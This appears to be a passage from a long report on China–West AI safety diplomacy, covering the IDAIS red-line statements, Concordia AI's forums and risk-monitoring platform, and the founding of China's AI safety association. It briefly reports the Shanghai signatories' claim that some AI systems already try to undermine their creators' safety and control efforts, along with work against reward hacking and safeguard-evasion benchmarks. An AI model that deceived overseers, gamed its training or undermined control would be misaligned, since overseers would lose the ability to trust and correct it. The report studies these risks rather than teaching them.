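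Most of the requests in the statement are for governments:

- register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability
- adopt domestic rules that follow common global standards
- give other countries access to their markets only if an international audit finds that those countries' rules meet the standards
- set up multilateral institutions that can enforce the red lines

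Developers would have to use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the same share that Yao, Xue and their co-authors had proposed for technology companies the previous October.

### Who signed in Beijing, and who was told

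The organisers' website lists 25 people as Beijing signatories, about half of them from Chinese institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24, including British government officials. The website lists no serving British official, so either Concordia AI made a mistake or the list has changed since.

Four signatories came from Chinese business: Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, RealAI's chief executive Tian Tian, and the investor Edward Tian. Concordia AI thought Zhang and Li especially notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about frontier risks. It also noted that the statement has no binding requirements and that neither Zhipu AI nor ByteDance had committed to any concrete safety measure. The other IDAIS statements do not bind companies either.

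On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement, names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. It does not name the officials but says that they "expressed enthusiasm". This is the organisers' description of their own guests, and the officials may only have been polite about a text that required nothing of them that day. 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments eleven months later. Lee had heard the case for red lines by then, but it had also been in the news, so his attendance does not show that the meeting influenced 01.AI's decision.

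Official language does not seem to have changed immediately. On 24 March, two weeks after the briefing, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum, a high-level meeting of Chinese officials with foreign experts and business leaders. Concordia AI found that the speech only repeated existing positions. It is not known whether Wu attended the briefing. Premier Li Qiang had already used the term "red line" in January when speaking about human control of AI.

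The effect was more visible among the scientists. On 19 March Xue Lan told the magazine *China Newsweek* that countries had obvious common interests in preventing loss of control, and that these could support global rules like those for aviation safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the Academy's founding chairman, called for keeping AI from crossing red lines. Concordia AI judged that these were probably the strongest public statements either man had made on AI safety.

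At a Chinese roundtable that month, Zhang proposed spending at least 10 or 15 percent of AI research budgets on safety and security, less than the third called for in the statement he had just signed. Zhang Ya-Qin, another signatory, proposed 10 percent at a forum in Shanghai in July. They may have thought a third would sound unreasonable to Chinese companies. But people in China could argue for the higher figure, since Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had not signed, supported it at the same forum.

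### Venice and the early-warning thresholds

The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, co-hosted the third dialogue in Venice in early September 2024. Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The participants worked on how to enforce the Beijing red lines.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) added early-warning thresholds below the red lines. Models below the thresholds need only limited testing, but once a model exceeds them, its developer has to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince scientists the design is safe. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Monitoring continues after release, with automatic checks that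 can shut down a system if it operates outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

The signatories wrote that this approach builds on voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies". Anthropic uses that name for its safety framework, and one of its researchers, Sam Bowman, signed the statement. Two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, also signed it, and ten months later the laboratory published a framework with early-warning "yellow lines". The Venice meeting is a documented route by which the idea could have reached the laboratory, but its staff could also have read Anthropic's policy online. The Chinese translation renders "responsible scaling policies" as 负责扩大政策, roughly "responsible expansion policy", which few readers would connect with an Anthropic document.

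The statement exists in two English versions. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, printed a text in which new safety funds would eventually reach "a third of AI research and development". The official English and Chinese texts say the funds should grow to a "significant fraction" of that spending. Gardels's article appeared just after the meeting, so he was probably working from an earlier draft. If so, someone removed the figure late in the drafting, but there is no public record of who did so or whether the objection came from the Chinese or the Western side.

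None of the four business signatories in Beijing signed again in Venice, but Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor, did sign there. The group as a whole changed less, with 18 of the 25 Beijing signatories signing again.

Zhang Ya-Qin made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy. He is well placed to know, but he is also a convenor of the dialogues, and he named no policy. TC260 published the first version of its framework that same month, so the Venice statement almost certainly came too late to affect it, though the Beijing statement could have.

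### Shanghai, and no listed meeting since

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, co-hosted the fourth dialogue in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Hinton, Yao, Russell, Zhou Bowen, Fu Ying and Xue Lan attended. The subject was deception, the fifth Beijing red line. In 2024 the signatories had said that no system should be capable of it. In Shanghai they wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and cited examples.

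The scientists asked governments to require safety evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring of advanced models before and after release. They also proposed red lines that outsiders could verify, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design. The emphasis on verification addresses a weakness of the Beijing list, whose vaguer terms make it easy for a developer to claim that it has not crossed a line. The scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, whom the organisers did not name.

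In July 2026 the organisers' website still listed Shanghai as the latest meeting. The series doesn't seem to have ended, since the Packard Foundation's 2026 grant gives it a year of core support. According to *Safe AI Forum*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the forum also researches AI incident reporting, crisis management and coordination between China and the West. Yawen Duan, one of the forum's senior researchers, worked for Concordia AI in 2024. Because so few people work in this field, an idea might reach a Chinese company through either organisation, and the company might not know or care which.

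### "AI safety as a global public good"

The idea of AI safety as a global public good, which appears in the title of the Venice statement, is the best candidate for one that moved from China to the West. In economics, a public good is something that people cannot easily be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as clean air. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain that the term might suit AI safety because a company pays the full cost of making its systems safe but shares the benefit with everyone. Each company and country is therefore tempted to let others pay.

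The Chinese report drafted under Xue Lan, "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", came out at Shanghai's World AI Conference two months before the Venice meeting, and Xue later signed the Venice statement. Eight future Venice signatories spoke at a forum Concordia AI held at the same conference, among them Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment (Concordia AI, 2024). At the forum, Wei Kai of CAICT said that outside testers provide a "public good" because they reduce the cost of safety for industry.

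The case for a Chinese origin is weaker than these dates suggest, because the general idea is much older. Blomquist and colleagues trace the economic theory behind it to articles by Paul Samuelson in the 1950s and cite a 2020 journal article for the view that AI technology might be a global public good. The term was also common in September 2024. A United Nations advisory body that included Zeng Yi used it that month for shared scientific knowledge, and Bengio and others used it for AI in the Manhattan Declaration, a call for inclusive scientific understanding of the technology. Blomquist and colleagues compare only statements from 2024, so their comparison cannot settle who first applied the phrase to AI safety.

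The two texts also use the phrase differently. Blomquist and colleagues read the Chinese report as treating the ability to govern AI as a shared resource and putting safety alongside reliability and fairness. The Venice signatories were concerned with catastrophic risk and technical means of prevention and verification. If they took the phrase from the Chinese report, they adopted little of its original meaning. Both groups are at least as likely to have taken a familiar term from international development and health policy.

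There is firmer evidence that the idea later moved out of China. Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, who co-wrote the Chinese report, also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues, along with several Oxford researchers and Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. Their co-authorship shows that they helped Western scholars examine the idea. It doesn't show that the Western authors adopted the Chinese version, and the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

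Chinese leaders have also used the phrase in a different sense. In Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a report on the following year's World AI Conference, Li Qiang calls AI itself an international public good and links this to helping developing countries build their capacity. This is an argument for wider access to the technology, and a government could fully accept it without agreeing to any safety tests.

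### Arguments for and against the dialogues

Guest and colleagues give two main reasons to hold such meetings. They may increase concern about AI risks, and understanding of them, among people who can act on them, and they may make it easier for governments to reach agreements later. A published statement can help with both. If American and Chinese developers each believe that the other side does not care about safety, each has a reason not to slow down. A joint statement by leading scientists makes that belief harder to hold.

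The Pugwash Conferences are the usual precedent for these dialogues. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because only a few governments held nuclear weapons and they could carry out whatever they agreed. Companies develop much of frontier AI, so the treaties that the Venice signatories want would have to bind firms as well as states.

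At Concordia AI's forum, Sheehan argued for the more modest goal of "safety in parallel", in which Chinese and American experts compare good practice and each side then improves its own without waiting for an agreement between leaders. On this view, the dialogues could be useful even if no treaty followed. At the same forum, Xue and Cuéllar said expert talks outside official channels were valuable, and acknowledged that the two governments may have had different expectations of their own AI dialogue.

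One objection to the dialogues is that scientists who discuss how to make powerful systems safe may accidentally reveal how to make them more powerful, which could help a rival or a reckless developer and could make laboratories reluctant to send anyone. Guest and colleagues recommend focusing on concepts and setting rules against sharing technical details. The published statements contain nothing that would help anyone build a stronger model. The risk may rise if the dialogues move on to the verification research that the Venice signatories asked for, since some safety work also advances capabilities, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

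Political backlash is another risk. Some Americans distrusted Pugwash partly because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist they saw as sympathetic to communism, and Lyndon Johnson's administration kept its distance for fear of attack. IDAIS takes no laboratory money, which protects it from the charge that it serves the companies, but Chinese critics could still point out that an American non-profit runs the series with American foundation money. American critics could object to the co-hosts, since the US has now added one of them, the Academy, to its Entity List. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants, which might limit what they can say.

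The most serious problem in measuring the dialogues' influence is the selection of people who already agree. Inviting people who will engage constructively makes sense, but their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese or Western scientists in general believe. Eleven people, three of them organisers, signed all of the first three statements. Neither Gao Wen, who thinks artificial general intelligence is a distant possibility, nor Yann LeCun signed any of them. Both had views on the question and could have shown whether the case for red lines persuades doubters.

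Zhang Peng and Li Hang are partial exceptions, because neither was known for such concerns before the Beijing dialogue. If their signatures in March 2024 reflected a real change of mind, there should be some trace of it in what Zhipu AI and ByteDance did afterwards.

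## Concordia AI and its work in both directions

Concordia AI (安远AI) works all year on the questions that scientists at the dialogues discuss for a few days at a time. In China, it runs forums and advises companies and official bodies. It also describes in English, for readers abroad, what Chinese officials, companies and researchers are doing about AI risk. It calls itself a social enterprise (a business with a public purpose) and says it is the only one in China focused on AI safety and governance.

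### Founder, staff and money

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI governance. He then became a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and researchers, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website. He is also an affiliate of GovAI, an AI policy research centre. GovAI's *Brian Tse* credits him with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and with presenting his research at DeepMind. That biography still uses the name Concordia Consulting, so his contact with both laboratories probably goes back to the firm's early years. Neither biography gives the year he founded the firm.

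Kwan Yee Ng, who manages much of the international work, previously worked with Wang Jisi, a professor at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies. She is also a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*.

Concordia AI gave its fullest public account of its funding in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, none of them connected with the report, and said that no government or political group funds it. It did not name the companies, give amounts or mention donors, so readers can't tell whether consulting fees or another source pays for its free reports, forums and model testing.

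### Forums and advice in China

Concordia AI co-hosted the Beijing Academy's safety forum in June 2023, then held its own forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The conference gives organisers access to officials as well as scientists. A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the 2024 forum, and Xi Jinping attended the conference for the first time in 2026.

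The 2024 forum had a wider range of opinion than the IDAIS meetings. Concordia AI (2024) lists Gao Wen, who signed none of the first three IDAIS statements, among the speakers. He discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommended making models easier to interpret and setting technical standards. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led one of the unofficial drafts of a national AI law, pointed out the limits of risk-based regulation. She said China was following a values-based strategy, and that its position as a "leading follower" meant its rules had to help the technology develop. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argued that openness contributes to safety because other scientists can check the work. Chinese companies could have learned from the forum that serious people worry about severe risks but disagree about what to regulate.

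The 2025 forum had more competition, with Concordia AI counting 16 forums on AI safety and governance at that year's conference. Concordia AI also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes. Participants agreed not to reveal who had said what, so outsiders cannot trace any idea through the workshop. In 2026 the forum turned to open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Its speakers included Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Alondra Nelson, an American scholar and former White House science official.

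Concordia AI's advisory work is less visible than its forums. Its best documented role is in the China AI Industry Alliance, where by May 2024 it held the post of deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee, seven months before the alliance issued the AIIA Commitments. But its priorities did not dominate the committee. By Concordia AI's own account, the committee's safety benchmark dealt mainly with content and data security. The closest the benchmark came to testing for loss of control was checking whether a model appealed for rights or showed "anti-humanity tendencies".

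Concordia AI's connections to TC260 are indirect. According to its *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), a TC260 working group on AI safety held its first meeting in March 2026, with Zhou Bowen as chair. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs, and the others come from state cybersecurity bodies and a police ministry research institute. Concordia AI holds none of the five posts, though it has worked closely with Zhou's laboratory.

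### How the capability threshold reached a Chinese audience

Some Western companies already had capability thresholds in their safety frameworks before companies jointly promised to set thresholds in the Seoul Commitments of May 2024. Concordia AI attended the Seoul summit as one of ten invited academic and civil society organisations.

Tse spoke in the ministers' session, and Concordia AI published his remarks. He asked governments to agree on red lines, to test continuously for early signs that a model was approaching one, and to prepare responses for when a model crossed a threshold. Under the Seoul Commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and acts on them, whereas Tse wanted the international community to define the lines and develop shared responses, which could include compulsory safety research and human oversight until a system was proven safe. He also brought an idea out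 of China by citing the five red lines from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing two months earlier.

About six weeks later, on 5 July 2024, the subject came up before a Chinese audience at Concordia AI's Shanghai forum. Bengio called for risk thresholds and early-warning mechanisms. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, explained that setting thresholds requires testers to measure marginal risk. This is what a model adds to what people could already do with a tool such as web search. A model may provide a lot of information about pathogens without making an attack any easier if a search engine would find the same information.

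The Chinese replies were about testing. Wei Kai said CAICT's benchmark helped assess red lines or "bottom lines" in AI, and stressed its coverage of social ethics. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory thought understanding of large-model risks was still limited and asked for more rigorous methods. In Concordia AI's summary, neither discussed what a developer should do when a model crosses a red line.

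At the same conference, Zhou Bowen proposed yellow warning lines as well as red ones, and a "45-degree law", which holds that safety should advance at about the same rate as capability. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets thresholds for developers.

Concordia AI was therefore involved at three points on the idea's route: the Seoul summit, the Shanghai forum and the writing of the Chinese framework. This is stronger evidence than a record of contact alone, but it isn't conclusive, because two of Zhou's researchers could also have brought the idea back from IDAIS's Venice meeting. The idea also did not spread far into industry. The AIIA Commitments of December 2024 cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and frontier safety research, but have no heading for thresholds, even though Concordia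 AI had a post on one of the alliance's committees.

### Explaining China to Western readers

The newsletter *AI Safety in China* reached issue 31 in October 2026. A typical entry describes a Chinese document or event, then gives the staff's interpretation under a separate heading. These interpretations are often cautious. For example, the 2025 World AI Conference released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, and Concordia AI wrote that the plan's practical effect was uncertain because no government body had publicly taken charge of it.

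The newsletter also reports news that does not help the case for cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, but had ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. More recent issues cover company practice, such as a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it.

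The longer *State of AI Safety in China* reports came out in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. For the 2024 edition, the team collected papers on frontier model safety to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It then looked at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who usually direct the research. It counted a research group as important if one of its members was among these authors on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities.

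The team also counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia AI's later counts as about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The exact growth rate is unreliable because the earlier figures are averages, the later ones are single months, and the rules for including a paper may have changed. The increase is still large enough to be real. It shows growing interest among researchers but gives almost no information about what companies do before releasing a model.

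The 2024 report was rather critical of company practice. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described their efforts to make models follow people's intentions and avoid toxic content, but had not disclosed tests for frontier risks. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, said that nearly 20 percent of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics, a claim Concordia AI called difficult to verify.

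Staff also explain Chinese rules in person. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk at an event run by FAR.AI, Ng said that developers must assess the safety of their own services when they register them with the government. Those assessments mostly concern social stability and data security. If regulators became worried about AI help with biological weapons, she said, they could ask developers to assess that risk too. She also pointed out that TC260, in its February 2024 document, had told providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as deception and self-replication but had set no concrete tests. A draft national standard in May left those risks out. A Western researcher who had read only the February document could easily have thought that China was about to require such tests.

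Ng also belonged to the writing group for the May 2024 interim version of Bengio's international scientific report, which 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists her among its contributors, though the list doesn't show which passages she wrote. Tse gave feedback on the report more openly, asking the writers in his Seoul remarks to extend the section on misuse of science from biology to chemistry and other fields.

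### Who uses the material

Concordia AI says that it briefed more than a dozen organisations on its first report, including Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum, the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Tony Blair Institute. Tse also handed the report to other participants at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. According to Concordia AI, the newsletter had more than 700 subscribers by May 2024, from AI laboratories, governments, think tanks and the media.

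Some evidence comes from outside Concordia AI. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* for the local news site SFist, reported that a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees. Ng's talk shows that FAR.AI, which helped start IDAIS, used Concordia AI as a guide to Chinese policy. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, is an hour-long conversation with Ng and Tse.

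Of Concordia AI's ties with governments, those with Singapore are the best documented. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities for AI safety, names Tse on its steering committee alongside people from the Frontier Model Forum, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua. Serving on the committee gives him more opportunity than a briefing would to influence what researchers in several countries work on next.

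These records show that laboratories and governments listen to Concordia AI, but none shows a Western laboratory changing a policy afterwards. Concordia AI has more likely affected what people in those laboratories believe about China, since many American opponents of regulation assume that Chinese developers ignore safety.

### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

In November 2025 Concordia AI launched a platform that runs its own tests on AI models. Developers publish assessments of their own models, but in different ways, and outside evaluations are usually one-off studies that can't show whether risks are rising. The platform covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and assesses cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

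Concordia AI's summary of the first results, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, uses two kinds of score. The capability score comes from tests of what a model can do, such as exploiting a software vulnerability or finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. The safety score comes from tests of its safeguards, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. A Risk Index for each area reflects both, so a very capable model with weak safeguards scores high. The summary gives no formula for the index, so readers cannot tell how far good safeguards can offset greater capability.

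The platform also identifies the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety scores, a group Concordia AI calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model belongs to the group if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of the models in the group were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

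The first report compared models released over the previous year. Some of its results were:

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | knowledge useful for cyberattacks | top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval2 | exploiting software vulnerabilities | top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | hacking exercises | top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| SOSBench-Bio | refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80% of requests; 35% refused under 20% |
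| StrongReject | resisting 31 ways of getting round safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | honesty | four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The highest Risk Index that Concordia AI had recorded so far rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Because this measure is a running maximum, one risky release raises it permanently, even if every later model is safer. The differences between developers are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Risk scores for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas. Scores for xAI's Grok rose sharply on loss of control, and those for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risks.

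The loss-of-control results are probably the weakest. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model can give false answers on a test for many reasons unrelated to escaping human control. The biology results are easier to interpret. Four models troubleshot laboratory procedures better than human experts, and if such a model also refuses few harmful requests, its developer has an obvious problem to fix.

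Open-weight and proprietary models scored about the same on capability and safety, with two exceptions. The most capable models were mostly proprietary, and open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. Open-weight models can still be less safe in use, because users can remove their safeguards.

Concordia AI published results for the first quarter of 2026 at the end of May. It found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The first report had found increases of 17 to 50 percent. Some of the larger rise may come from changes to the tests or scoring in the new version.

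The platform also makes Concordia AI's undisclosed consulting fees matter more, because the organisation now grades Chinese developers and has not said whether any of them is a client. The first results do not appear to favour Chinese companies, since the two model families with steady low risk were both American. But a critic could suspect a bias towards finding risk, because an organisation that sells safety advice benefits when tests show poor safety.

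### An advocate as well as a reporter

Concordia AI openly advocates cooperation between China and the West on frontier risks, and the 2024 report includes its own proposals for working with China on AI governance. Concordia therefore has a reason to present China to Western readers as taking these risks seriously, and to present the subject to Chinese officials as a normal concern abroad.

Concordia AI's tone varies with its audience. In Seoul, Tse told ministers that a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories in China were testing for threats such as cybersecurity and jailbreaking, and his published remarks give CAICT's safety benchmark as an example. Concordia AI's report from the same month had described what appears to be the same benchmark as mainly concerned with content and data security. Both statements can be true, but a minister who heard only the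 speech would have had a better impression of Chinese testing than a reader of the report.

The gap is wider in opinion pieces. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (*Time*), attacked the American argument that regulation is pointless because China doesn't care about safety. He is right that this argument is flawed, since a country can have good reasons to regulate its own companies whatever its rivals do. Whether China takes "AI safety" seriously depends on what the term covers. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI* (*New York Times*), argued that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social risks, such as deepfakes of leaders or chatbots that create psychological dependence. He saw only limited signs that Beijing was starting to take large-scale threats more seriously.

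Chan's view is closer to Concordia AI's own 2024 report than to the headline in *Time*. The report found that top leaders were promoting both faster development and stronger safety, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and that industry bodies worked mainly on content and data security. TC260's later frameworks show that official concern has grown since then, but the more detailed publications are still a better guide to Chinese policy than the speeches and articles.

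There is less independent evidence of Concordia AI's influence inside China than of its access abroad. Elmgren and colleagues, who do not work for Concordia AI, name it as Shanghai AI Laboratory's partner on the 2025 risk framework and describe the laboratory's approach as building on global best practices, but they do not say which parts came from Concordia AI.

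## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The intermediaries drew on their foreign contacts to create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Several of its leading figures had signed statements with Western scientists and had seen other governments set up AI safety institutes. In February 2025 they presented the association in Paris as a Chinese counterpart to those institutes. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to, but it has no known power over Chinese companies.

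### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite fierce opposition. China sent a group of academics led by Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui and signed a declaration promising support for "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the same summit, and Singer and colleagues think these announcements made a few well-connected Chinese experts want one of their own. Their account draws on dozens of interviews, so it is better evidence of motive than the order of events alone.

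In Seoul in May 2024, a group of foreign governments agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes. China was present but was not part of the group. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting as individuals. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists observers' private explanations for China's absence. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute that the network would then refuse to admit. Nobody outside the governments seems to know which explanation is right.

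The experts' best opportunity in China came in July 2024, when the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system without saying which risks it should cover. A senior official from Jiangsu Province then wrote about this goal in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. His article shows that an official could read the clause as covering frontier AI, though not that the leadership meant it that way. Elmgren and colleagues recall that many observers expected a national institute that would test models.

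Several groups tried to become China's AI safety institute. One launched in Shanghai in July 2024 and another in Beijing in September, and websites appeared that claimed to represent one. Officials and scholars seemed to be arguing over the institute's form, leader and members, and months passed without an announcement.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, was the most visible contender. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and briefed the UN Security Council. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In a speech at the United Nations that September, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. He also leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, which acts as a safety institute for the city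 and appears to test Chinese models.

The name on Zeng's slide is a literal translation of the association's Chinese name. A website using that Chinese name existed by September 2024, but it named no people or organisations, and weeks later experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart. Either the national network was already being planned under that name, or Zeng was promoting a proposal that the government later adopted in a different form. Zeng eventually became one of the association's listed experts, and his institute at the Academy of Sciences became a member, but Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai group did not.

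### The launch

The association held its first event, an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, on 11 February 2025. The hosts' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), reports more than 60 experts and 150 registrations. Staff of the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution, the Future of Life Institute and the Frontier Model Forum attended.

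The foreign speakers talked most about extreme risk. Max Tegmark wanted powerful systems to pass safety standards before deployment, as medicines do. His remarks at the Beijing Academy's conference eight months earlier had drawn enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control depends on the few countries with the most advanced technology, and that a worldwide network of safety institutes would be central to that effort.

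The speakers closest to the Chinese government spoke about other subjects. Hu Guodong, who directs an industry ministry laboratory, described the uses of AI in farming, business and medicine. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, covered national standards and cited the AIIA Commitments, then two months old, as proof that Chinese industry was acting on AI safety. Andrew Yao said that AI brought many risks along with its promise. A foreign guest would have heard real concern from a scientist but little about the government's plans.

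### A network of eight institutions

The association has eight members. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation are academic bodies. The Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are research institutes. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) belong to the industry ministry. Tsinghua provides the association's address and telephone number.

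Unlike the other members, CCID had done little international work on AI. It provides research and support to industry bodies, coordinates more than twenty of them, including the national semiconductor association, and has a military-industry arm. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for economic development among members mostly concerned with safety.

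In Chinese the association is called 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the order may differ because foreigners at a safety summit want to hear about safety, while officials in Beijing want growth. The founders don't seem to have settled on one name. Fu Ying wrote "Network" in her English article on the launch, and the Tsinghua institute's headline about the Paris event put "Development" first.

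"Network" is the more accurate word for the association. Canada, France and India also divide the work of a safety institute among existing bodies. In China, this design spared the government from choosing among institutions that all had some claim to lead. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended side events in Paris, gave a less favorable account. It described a loose grouping without a secretariat and took this as a sign that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. The two explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to avoid choosing a lead institution.

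### The founding text

At the Paris event the association shared an initiative with six proposals, in English and Chinese:

- **Governance:** the United Nations should be the central forum, while safety institutes discuss common risks, share good practice and help the world keep track of the most advanced systems and curb dangerous models.
- **Misuse:** countries should act together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime.
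- **Substantial risks:** scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines and prepare early warning for the most dangerous systems. Countries should spend more on safety research.
- **Transparency:** research institutions, companies and governments should share information on standards and rules.
- **Safeguards:** countries should set up research networks and a global panel of experts to identify and assess risks.
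- **Capacity:** leading AI countries should help developing countries with infrastructure, testing platforms and training.

The proposal on substantial risks matters most for tracing ideas from abroad. In English, it asks scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. The Chinese text uses 预警 ("early warning") and has no word for a threshold. A warning can be a general alert from an official or a scientist, without any commitment to a measurable level. Foreign commentators, including Singer and colleagues, have quoted the stronger English version.

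That version very probably owes something to the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Five months earlier, Yao, Fu and Xue Lan had signed the Venice statement, which proposed early-warning thresholds below the red lines. The two texts share both people and a distinctive phrase, which is better evidence than either would be alone. Much of the Venice statement's content was left out, however. The association's English text leaves the thresholds to scientists and governments without suggesting a level, and it does not ask developers for the safety cases that the Venice signatories wanted.

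### What the association does, compared with Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States set up their institutes as new government organisations. Both test models from their countries' companies for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Both also do research, which in Britain includes work on safety cases. The British institute had more than 100 full-time staff and its own budget. By the Paris summit, the two institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

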